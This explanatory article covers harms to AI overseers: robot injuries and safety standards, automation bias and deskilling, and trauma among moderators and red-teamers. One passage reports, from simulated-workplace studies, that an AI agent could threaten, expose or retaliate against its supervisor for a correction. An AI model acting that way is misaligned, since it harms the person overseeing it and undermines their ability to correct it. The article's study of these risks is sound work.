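# Harm to the people who supervise AI systems, and safeguards against depending on the systems

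## What supervising an AI system involves and how it can harm the supervisor

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. Factories assign people to watch robots, and car companies put people in automated vehicles to supervise the driving. Software firms have people check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. AI developers pay people to read, rate and test what models produce. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

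Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that research on supervising AI systems has concentrated on the results and much less on the people who do the work. The overseer, the person assigned to monitor the system and intervene, can get hurt. Some overseers stand next to heavy machinery, and some read disturbing text all day. An overseer can also become so dependent on the system that they can no longer intervene, and then their oversight no longer protects anyone.

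Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, the overseer must be assigned to the role, trained for it and have a place in an organisation. A passer-by who notices a stranded delivery robot is therefore not overseeing it. On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

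It can do so at three levels, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** The person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection.** The person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy.** The person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

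A radiologist manages a handover by reading a brain scan unaided after the software crashes. Error detection means noticing that working software has missed a bleed. Synergy requires catching such errors without overruling the software when it is right.

A system often gives no warning when a person needs to take over. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that a system will pass control to a person when it meets an unusual situation. Many systems cannot detect when they have reached their limits, and some have no mechanism for handing over control. The overseer then has to notice the error before taking over.

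### Four working days

A technician who maintains robot arms that load parts into presses might start the day by reading the night shift's fault log. The arms work behind fences or light barriers, and the technician mostly watches from outside. When a gripper starts dropping parts, the technician stops the cell, cuts and locks off its power, goes in and replaces a worn sensor. Correcting the arm's path afterwards is more delicate because the arm needs power, and the technician may have to stand near it with a handheld control while it moves slowly. The movements are harder to predict when a learned model chooses them than when the arm follows a fixed program. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a factory robot that helps with assembly as an example of a system that might need a stop button or a manual control. If the button malfunctions,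 the technician appears to have control of the robot but doesn't.

A safety operator rides in an automated vehicle and takes the wheel when it makes a mistake. One advertisement on JobTarget, a recruitment site, is for people who are comfortable driving six to eight hours a day and can stay focused for long periods. The operator helps to run test cases, notes the weather and anything the vehicle does unexpectedly, and completes a shift log, a vehicle checklist, a route summary and any incident reports. In Futurism's *A Self-Driving Car's Human Operator Says He Takes Over*, an operations lead at the start-up Drive.ai described the posture as one hand on the steering wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. Some of Tesla's robotaxis instead carry a monitor who keeps a finger on a stop switch, according to Electrek (2025). Electrek also reported a San Francisco passenger's account of a safety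 driver who fell asleep at least three times in one ride, until the car's attention alarm woke him each time.

Other people who oversee vehicles now work at a desk, where the strain can be of the opposite kind. KrASIA describes how Yu Fei, a remote assistant at the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, worked during a hailstorm over Beijing in September 2025. The cars' emergency systems had pulled them over. For several hours Yu went from car to car on her screens, checking that each had stopped safely and phoning the passengers still inside.

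Developers who supervise coding agents have quieter days. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise these agents. Much of the work came before the agent started. A developer might update a file of standing instructions, list things the agent must never delete, agree on a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. While an agent runs, it may issue an approval prompt, a request for permission before it takes an action such as running a command. Few of the developers followed the agent's reasoning as it worked; they glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. Afterwards, they reviewed the work file by file. If they found a mistake and asked the agent to fix it, they had to repeat the whole review because the agent might have changed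 something elsewhere. One participant read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

How much of this counts as oversight is debatable. Faas and colleagues adopt a taxonomy in which an overseer stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who must approve every step is part of the process, and if they approve as a matter of routine, no oversight takes place.

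Reviewers label, rate or test model output. Some compare pairs of answers so that a developer can train a model on their preferences, and others, known as red-teamers, try to provoke harmful responses. Faas and colleagues followed eight reviewers for three months, all tutors on a university statistics course in which 159 students worked through exercises with an AI assistant. Between teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised conversations, looked for places where the assistant had behaved badly, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the load tolerable and had considerable freedom in how they worked. They disliked the repetition, the distance from students and from one another, and not being able to see whether their feedback changed anything. The feedback was incorporated into the assistant only once. Full-time labellers have a harder job because they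 review model output for a whole shift, and the material may describe violence or abuse.

### The routes to harm

People who work beside or inside the machine they supervise can be physically injured. A robot arm can strike or crush a technician, and a safety operator is inside the vehicle if it crashes. Drivers who supervise their own partly automated cars run the same risk. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the driver died in the crash.

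Reviewers have to look at violent, sexual or hateful material that a model produces or that its developers want it to recognise. Repeated exposure to this material may cause lasting distress, even when the system works as its developers intended.

The system could also act against its supervisor. An AI agent with access to a person's email and files could use them to threaten that person, expose private information or retaliate for a correction. Most evidence of such acts comes from simulated workplaces.

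Mental overload is a much more ordinary harm. It comes from too many alerts, too much output to read, or an emergency that affects twenty vehicles at once. Having too little to do is also a strain. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes how monitoring for long periods can make a job monotonous, stressful or far removed from the expertise the person was hired for. A radiologist who used to interpret scans, for example, may now spend the day checking an AI's interpretations.

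Finally, an overseer can be blamed for an accident they had no real means of preventing. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Overseers' own sense of responsibility can differ from what they are officially assigned. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

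### How dependence turns into harm

Dependence causes harm more slowly than these hazards and takes three main forms. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Emotional dependence is a need for an AI system's comfort, company or reassurance that is strong enough to harm the person or their judgement. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people no longer practise because a machine does the work, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

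Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers can reliably reduce a risk only if they know enough about the situation, intend to reduce the risk, have the self-control to act on that intention, and have some way to change what the system does. Dependence on the system undermines these conditions until the overseer no longer notices failures, no longer wants to intervene, or no longer can.

Researchers have studied failure to notice longer than the other forms, mostly in aviation and process control, and the standard terms come from those fields. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance, or depending on a system more than its reliability justifies. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard to the consequences for human performance, so that the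 operator's job consists of the tasks left over, as it does in many oversight jobs.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. This differs from reliance, which is behaviour. People usually rely more on systems they trust more, but workload and lack of time can weaken this link. A developer who distrusts an agent's code may still accept it at the end of a long day because nobody has time to read it, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that reliance.

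Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with the system's capability; when it is poor, the system can get much worse while trust barely changes. Specificity is how far a person trusts particular functions or modes separately instead of trusting the machine as a whole. A safety operator whose overall confidence in the car is about right on average, but who trusts it as much in heavy rain as on a dry motorway, will be unprepared when it fails in the rain.

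Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually worked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the person follows bad advice. Experts and beginners are both susceptible. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and the review found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so telling supervisors to pay attention is a poor safeguard.

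An inattentive supervisor loses situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will probably do next. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that automation bias has harmed both users and bystanders, in cases that range from false legal accusations to death.

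An overseer may also notice a problem and let it pass. Someone who has grown attached to a system may be reluctant to report it or shut it down. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right, and that they defer to its apparent expertise when the data are complex. A reviewer who never learns what happened to earlier corrections has less reason to make the next one.

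The last failure is being unable to act. An overseer may see the danger and want to act, but no longer have the skill to land the aircraft or repair the code by hand. A switch that doesn't work, missing authority or too little time can also prevent a skilled overseer from acting. Training helps with lost skill but not with these external obstacles.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Injury records from employers, regulators and accident investigators show that people were harmed and often how. They usually omit how many hours people spent near the machines, so readers can rarely calculate an injury rate from them. They are also more likely to include a broken arm than months of bad sleep. A news report or a passenger's video shows only that something happened once, if the account is accurate.

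Experiments can show causes. If researchers assign people at random to two versions of an interface and one group catches more errors, the interface is probably the reason. But most studies of oversight are short and take place in laboratories, so they may miss boredom and loss of skill, which take longer to develop.

Surveys and interviews record how supervisors experience the work. Large surveys can estimate how common a complaint is, though people are unreliable at reporting their own lapses of attention. The interview studies are small. Faas and colleagues studied eight tutors on a single course, and 12 of the 17 developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues worked for the same company as the researchers. Such studies are good for finding problems that nobody had thought to measure, but they can't show how widespread those problems are.

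In simulations, researchers place an AI system in an invented workplace and record what it does. This can show, without putting anyone at risk, that a system is capable of threatening a supervisor under certain conditions, but not how often this would happen in a real office or how the threat would affect the supervisor.

The evidence also covers different groups of people. Research on emotional dependence is mainly about people who choose to talk to chatbots, often for company. Overseers interact with the system for a different reason, relate to it differently and usually have an employer, so applying those findings to oversight work is an inference.

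## Preventing injury by robots and other machines

Injury by a machine has the longest record of any hazard that overseers face. The first robot-related death in the United States happened in a car factory in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The arm kept running, and nobody found the worker for half an hour. Layne (2023) describes this case and counts later ones in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*.

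### Who gets hurt and how

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries for deaths involving robots. Because the census has no separate code for robots, Layne looked for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton" in the short description of each death, then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Most of the robots (34) were fixed in place.

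In 24 of the 41 cases, somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those case descriptions give the type of work, and 12 of the 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are often short and hold up production, so people may be tempted to skip the full shutdown. NIOSH and its state partners have investigated several deaths of this kind. In one, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, and died when the moulding machine began its next cycle.

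Descriptions mention maintenance in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after 2004. Part of the increase may come from fuller descriptions, since the census allowed much longer text from 2011.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) studied injuries that people survived. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports held by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, usually breaking a person's leg or foot. Sanders and colleagues see a need for guards, and for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet. A sensor that detects a person standing in front of a machine may still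 miss fingers reaching round the side.

Compensation claims also include minor injuries. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state insurer's database. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible matches and found that 1,076 involved a robot. About 85% of these claims were for medical care only, with no more than seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion such as lifting robot parts caused 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. One claimant was reaching under an automated vehicle for its safety switch when the wheel moved and ran over his hand. The median claim cost $532, but six claims from people left permanently unable to work made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

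Temporary-help agencies accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, and 98 of those came from people working in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that agency workers often don't know the workplace and may have had too little safety training. The same concern applies to agency staff brought in to watch a robot cell over a holiday.

Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards and better robots may have helped. That is plausible, but the claims, like most injury records, don't include the hours people spent near the machines. The database also probably omits some large factories, because Ohio allows some employers to insure themselves. Layne's count of deaths also lacks the hours people spent near robots. The deaths stayed roughly level while the number of robots installed worldwide each year grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017.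 Each robot may have become less dangerous, or fewer people may have worked close to one.

Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat a fixed program, and the Ohio data end in 2020. The records therefore contain little evidence about robots whose movements are controlled by a learned model. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues count overseers as a group. The closest group in the Ohio data is industrial machinery mechanics, who had 56 claims and whose work is similar to that of the technician who tends robot arms.

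### Keeping people away from a moving robot

OSHA's technical manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, ranks protective measures by preference. Removing the hazard comes first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as fences and sensors. Procedures, training and protective clothing come last because they depend on people doing the right thing every time. OSHA describes the most common problem as overfamiliarity, in which someone knows the robot so well that they put themselves in a dangerous position. Training does not reliably prevent such complacency.

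The best time to remove a hazard is before anyone installs the robot. If a sensor gets dirty every week, the designer can mount it where a technician can clean it from outside the fence. A smaller robot may be strong enough for the job, and rounded edges on its gripper make a collision less harmful. But a robot with a low payload can still be dangerous, for example if it holds a blade. OSHA warns that robots that carry as little as 3 kg can be part of very dangerous applications.

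A fixed fence keeps people out, and an interlocked gate stops the robot if someone opens it. Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners can detect a person and stop the robot without a physical barrier. The system also has to prevent a restart while someone is inside. In one accident that OSHA describes, a robot in automatic mode had stopped only because the reflector of a light-beam sensor was dirty. When a service worker cleaned the reflector, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker.

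The Ohio claims are not enough to determine how much a cage around a robot helps. Of the 1,076 claims, 336 involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved a robot with one, but the other descriptions did not give enough information to tell. The number of caged and uncaged robots in the state is also missing.

A robot that has only been stopped can start again while someone is servicing it. Lockout/tagout is a procedure for preventing this. The technician switches off every energy source, locks the switches in the off position, and attaches a tag with their name. They then release any stored energy, because springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can still move an arm or give a shock after the mains power is off. Finally, they check that the machine cannot start. A lock on the switch would have prevented an incident described by OSHA, in which a worker accidentally tripped the power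 switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand.

Isolation does not prevent every injury. In 202 of the Ohio claims, the robot had no power, and a technician can still strain their back lifting a motor or fall off the machine.

### Working close to a robot that still has power

A technician who corrects a robot's path often stands inside the fence while the arm moves. OSHA's manual calls for doing this work in manual mode, which limits every part of the robot to 250 mm per second. At that speed an arm takes four seconds to cover a metre, which usually gives a person time to step away if there is room. The layout therefore needs enough clearance between the robot and any wall or post. In another of OSHA's examples, a robot pinned a worker against a post.

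The person inside also carries an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the handheld control. The robot can move only while they hold the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. The robot should also be controllable from only one place, so that a colleague at the main panel cannot start it while someone is beside it.

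Other robots share a space with people during normal production. One way to prevent injury is to limit the force of any contact, either by using a robot too weak to hurt anyone or by fitting sensors in the joints that stop it when it meets resistance. The permitted force and pressure depend on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. Contact is called transient when a moving arm bumps a free hand, and quasi-static when the arm presses the hand against a table. The designer has to measure the forces for each likely contact and prevent any contact with the face, temples or throat. The employer then has to check that nobody has raised the robot's speed limit or fitted a sharper tool.

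Learned control makes some of these measures more important. OSHA notes that even fixed programs contain rare movements that surprise people, and a technician who has watched a learned system for a month may have seen only some of the movements it can make. The technician's knowledge of where the arm normally goes is therefore much less useful. Fences and lockout still work because they do not depend on predicting the robot. Limits on speed, force and reach also still work if a separate safety function enforces them and the learned model cannot change them.

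### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the third edition in 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO treats as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including its tools, fences and surrounding equipment. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public. OSHA's manual still refers to the older edition, so employers who rely on it should also check the newer requirements. Laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation impose separate duties.

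ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists the main changes to Part 1:

- ISO added design requirements and clarified those for functional safety, meaning the parts of the control system that people's safety depends on.
- Robots now fall into Class I or Class II for those requirements, and a new test measures the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert.
- The standard covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.
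- Requirements for robots that work with people, which used to be in a separate document called ISO/TS 15066, are now in the standard itself. Most of them are in Part 2.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because ISO reasons that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm might be harmless when it hands someone a cardboard box and dangerous when it hands them sheet metal. An overseer told that a robot is "collaborative" should ask what it will be holding, how fast it will move and who tested that combination.

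The cybersecurity requirement also helps protect workers. If someone can change a speed limit over the network, the technician who relies on that limit has no protection and may not know it. As a simple check, OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, with those from the last inspection. A different code means somebody has changed a setting.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

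Part 1 covers emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops separately. The first two are easy to confuse, and an overseer needs to know which one they are relying on.

A person who sees danger can press an emergency stop button within easy reach, and the robot stops whatever it is doing. The robot must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset alone must not start it moving. People should rarely need this button. It is also weak protection for someone working alone, who may not be able to reach it once the robot has trapped them.

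A protective stop is normally automatic. When someone opens a gate or breaks a light beam, the safety system stops the robot before they reach it. This may happen many times a day. Depending on the design, the robot restarts when a person presses a button outside the fence, or by itself once the sensors confirm that the space is empty. Automatic restart is safe only if the sensors cover the whole space, including anywhere a technician might kneel behind a machine.

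A stop can cut the robot's power at once, bring the robot to a controlled halt and then cut power, or halt it and leave the power on. OSHA describes a version of the third kind in which sensors monitor the motionless robot. Such a stop reduces wear and allows a quick restart, but it does not replace lockout, because the motors are still live.

### How much distance a person needs

A robot without a fence can use scanners or cameras to slow down and stop as someone approaches, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to be still before the person can touch it. If both move towards each other at constant speed, the smallest safe distance S at the moment of detection is:

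S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C

- v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within range until the robot starts to brake.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is still.
- B is the distance the robot travels while it brakes.
- C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions.

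Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot then takes another 0.4 s and a distance B of 0.2 m to stop. The allowance C is 0.2 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m before the robot stops, and the robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it begins to brake. Adding B and C gives a total distance of 1.3 m.

Now suppose the system uses a perception model to find people in camera images, which adds 0.3 s to the reaction time. The person covers 1.28 m and the robot 0.4 m before braking, so the distance rises to 2.08 m. Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm because the person and the robot are both still moving. If the robot is small enough to treat as a point, the area that people must keep clear grows to more than two and a half times its former size.

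Slowing the robot recovers only part of this distance. At 0.25 m/s, with the same stopping time and braking distance, the required separation is still 1.78 m. A robot moving that slowly would stop sooner than assumed here, but most of the separation comes from the person's walking speed.

The calculation also has to use the longest possible delay. If a model usually responds in 0.1 s but occasionally takes 0.4 s, the distance always has to allow for 0.4 s. The formula also assumes that the system detects the person. If the model fails to recognise a technician crouching with a toolbox, the robot never brakes, so no distance is enough. A designer can avoid both problems by letting a separate safety-rated scanner trigger the stop and using the learned model only to plan the robot's work.

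A robot's stopping time can change after installation, for instance if its brakes wear or it carries a heavier load. ISO's new edition includes a method for measuring stopping time and distance, and OSHA advises employers to keep checking both once the robot is in use.

### The death of Ronald Adams

Ronald Adams Sr. died in April 2025 at the carmaker Stellantis's Dundee engine plant in Michigan. The state's workplace safety regulator, MIOSHA, recorded that the 63-year-old machine repairman was doing maintenance near a conveyor line on 7 April when a motorised arm pinned him to the conveyor and crushed him. According to The Blade's *Employee killed in workplace accident at Dundee Engine Plant* (2025), the sheriff's office received the call at about 1:25 a.m., and the company confirmed that an employee had died.

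A lawsuit by Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams, provides more detail. ATV's *Robot ubio radnika u kompaniji*, a Serbian-language summary of the Detroit News's reporting on the court filings, describes Adams working on a large industrial washer for engine parts. A robotic arm carried parts to and from the washer. Two colleagues left him working alone while they took a break, and a few minutes later one came back and found him trapped.

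The widow alleges that the plant lacked proper guards and safe procedures, and that someone had used a special key to bypass the washer's safety mechanism. The bypass allegedly let Adams work on the washer while the equipment around it, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. Her lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. Fives Cinetic, which supplied the washer, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had applied safe working procedures. The filings also include a worker's report, made two days before the death, that the robotic system had moved while in a test mode. A judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the case, but that does not establish that the allegations are true.

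*One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr* (White, 2026) reports further claims from workers that managers circulated "cheater keys" that made open safety gates register as closed, and that nobody updated the signs marking lockout points after the plant moved the equipment. These claims remain allegations, and White writes for a socialist site that campaigns against both the company and the union. White also calls the machine an overhead gantry crane, while the lawsuit refers to a robotic arm. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026), MIOSHA said in July 2026 that the "case remains open", and it had not released any findings by then.

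If the lawsuit's account is right, Adams was repairing one machine when another killed him. OSHA's manual warns of this situation. Before anyone starts a repair, the employer needs to identify and lock off every machine that can reach the spot where the worker will stand. An arm with no power and no stored energy cannot move, even if someone has used a bypass key to override the gate switch. None of the published accounts suggests that a learned model controlled the equipment.

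### Humanoid robots

When a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, brakes usually hold its joints in place, although OSHA notes that a leak in a hydraulic system can cause an arm to drop on someone. A humanoid robot normally collapses when someone cuts the power, along with whatever it is carrying, because it stays upright on two legs by constantly adjusting its joints. The person who pressed the stop button is the most likely to be underneath, because they had to be close to the robot to reach it.

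A safer stop would have the robot put down its load and crouch or sit before switching off its motors. This takes longer than cutting the power, so people need to be further away when the stop begins. It also requires the balance controller to keep working, and a fault in that controller may be the reason for the stop. An overseer needs to know what the stop button does on their robot, and to stand further away than the robot could reach if it fell.

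In September 2026, the American manufacturer Agility Robotics introduced the Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work safely near people. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers. The Digit 5 can carry about 23 kg, up from 16 kg, so a fall could do more damage. Claims Journal adds that humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a greater risk to people nearby.

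Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. That equals about 33 years of full-time work by one person, which is far too little to estimate the rate of rare, serious injuries. Most of those hours must have come from earlier models, which worked behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about how safe it is to stand next to a Digit 5.

Safety staff at humanoid companies can also clash with their employers. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that Figure had fired him for warning executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance. Gruendel did not allege that a robot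 had injured anyone, but employees who work beside prototypes need such warnings to reach someone who will act on them.

In 2025 ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Such a standard has to define a safe stop for a machine that would fall if its power were cut. An employer considering using a humanoid without barriers can ask the manufacturer for test results showing how long the robot takes to reach a stable position, how far it can fall, and what happens if its balance controller fails. If the manufacturer cannot provide these results, the employer should keep the barriers.

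## Protecting reviewers from disturbing material

Reviewers work at a desk, so their main hazard is what they have to read and watch. Many of them oversee an automated system even if their job title doesn't mention one. On a large social media platform, software removes most of the posts that break the rules and passes the doubtful ones to content moderators, who correct its decisions. Red-teamers check a model earlier, usually before its developer releases it. People who label raw data, such as accounts of abuse that a filter should learn to recognise, are less clearly overseers because they are not watching a system at work. They still see much the same material as moderators, according to *Trauma behind the algorithm* (2026), so they need the same protection.

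*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) recruited 166 moderators for a survey through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 90% of them reviewed sexually explicit material, 68% reviewed material related to terrorism, and 66% reviewed physical or sexual abuse of children. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content. Some AI developers have used the same kind of labour. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that people who had worked on ChatGPT were protesting alongside moderators for Meta and TikTok.

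### Seeing harmful material and writing it

Secondary trauma is distress from exposure to other people's traumatic experiences. Its symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), including unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to details of traumatic events, even through pictures and video, can count as a cause of PTSD if it is part of someone's job. Moderators in the international survey reported an average of 13 unwanted work-related memories in two weeks. Indirect exposure is less likely than a direct physical threat to cause lasting illness, but few other jobs involve as much indirect exposure as moderation.

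Red-teamers also have to produce some of the material. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to write as a white supremacist would, change the wording until the model complies, and document the result. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risk. The tester may feel guilt or shame. Psychologists call this reaction moral injury when it comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

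Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect testers from distress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less when the learner communicated only by text. The paper also cites interviews in which red-teamers described nightmares, persistent guilt, and feeling worse about themselves the better they were at the work.

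Pendse and colleagues then look for protective practices in four professions that share part of the red-teamer's job.

| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | What red teams could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a malicious character | A routine for leaving the role, such as logging out of an account used only for testing, and talking with colleagues about how the role felt |
| Therapists | Thinking about harm that never seems to end | A varied mix of projects, and a sense of contributing to a wider effort |
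| Conflict photographers | Documenting disturbing events in detail | A personal list of warning signs, such as heavier drinking or poor sleep, that tells someone to cut down |
| Content moderators | Reviewing such material over and over | Smaller images, no sound, and paid peer supporters who have done the job |

This is an argument by analogy. Pendse and colleagues did not measure how common the harm is among red-teamers or test any of these practices on them. The analogy is also imperfect. A photographer's subjects have really suffered, whereas a red-teamer's victim is often imaginary, but the red-teamer has to invent the cruelty. Pendse and colleagues also mention an early red-teaming study by Anthropic whose participants felt positive about their tasks.

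### How common the harm is

Better measurements exist for moderators. On questionnaires, 26% of the international moderators scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48% above the cut-off for depression. Gauthier and colleagues also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers whose jobs did not involve disturbing content. The rates were 26% for PTSD and 42% for depression among the moderators, and 15% and 31% in the comparison group. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance.

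Trained interviewers then assessed both Seattle groups. They diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19 moderators and a current mood disorder in three, and found neither in the comparison group. The paper's statement that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder therefore rests on three people. The interviewers did rate the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe on average, though mostly too mild for a diagnosis. Employers should treat the questionnaire figures as a sign of how many people may need help, not as a count of people with a disorder.

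*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company in the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 17% of students in an older study that used the same questionnaire. In an earlier anonymous online survey that anyone could answer, the figure for moderators was 35%. That figure may be higher because distressed moderators were more willing to answer an open survey, but the two groups of moderators also differed in age, sex and location.

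Related jobs show a similar pattern. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) cites a US task force on internet crimes against children in which 25% reported high levels of secondary traumatic stress. Psychiatrists have also begun to describe individual moderators. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of PTSD from a hospital in Barcelona.

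A substantial minority of moderators are probably distressed, and a smaller number probably have a disorder a clinician would diagnose. It is harder to say how much of this the work causes, because neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Spence and DeMarco assessed people before they started the job. In the Seattle group, 11 of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, and some may have had it before they became moderators.

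### Avoiding the exposure

The surest way to protect reviewers is to keep disturbing material from reaching them. Software can handle many obvious violations, and a file identical to one that a moderator has already judged should not need another human review. But filtering leaves people with the material that software cannot judge, which may be worse than average. Pendse and colleagues expect something similar in red-teaming, where automated testing could leave human testers with the strangest and most disturbing cases. An employer that installs a filter should therefore check what kind of material remains in the queue as well as how much. Spence and DeMarco consider the benefit of filtering limited because people still have to review what the software flags, and they cite no trial that measured the effect of filtering on reviewers' health.

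Meta lets its moderators blur images and remove their colour. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested both measures with 309 online workers, who acted as moderators and judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see the images unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Afterwards the workers read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Neither blurring nor greyscale reduced anxiety, low mood or the number of unwanted memories.

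In a second study, 365 people chose their own image format. About 70% chose unaltered images, and half of that group wanted to be sure they judged the images accurately. The people who chose blur or greyscale believed it softened the experience, but their anxiety rose just as much and they rated their unwanted memories as more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with. Blurring may also fail because people imagine what they cannot see, and participants who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into this.

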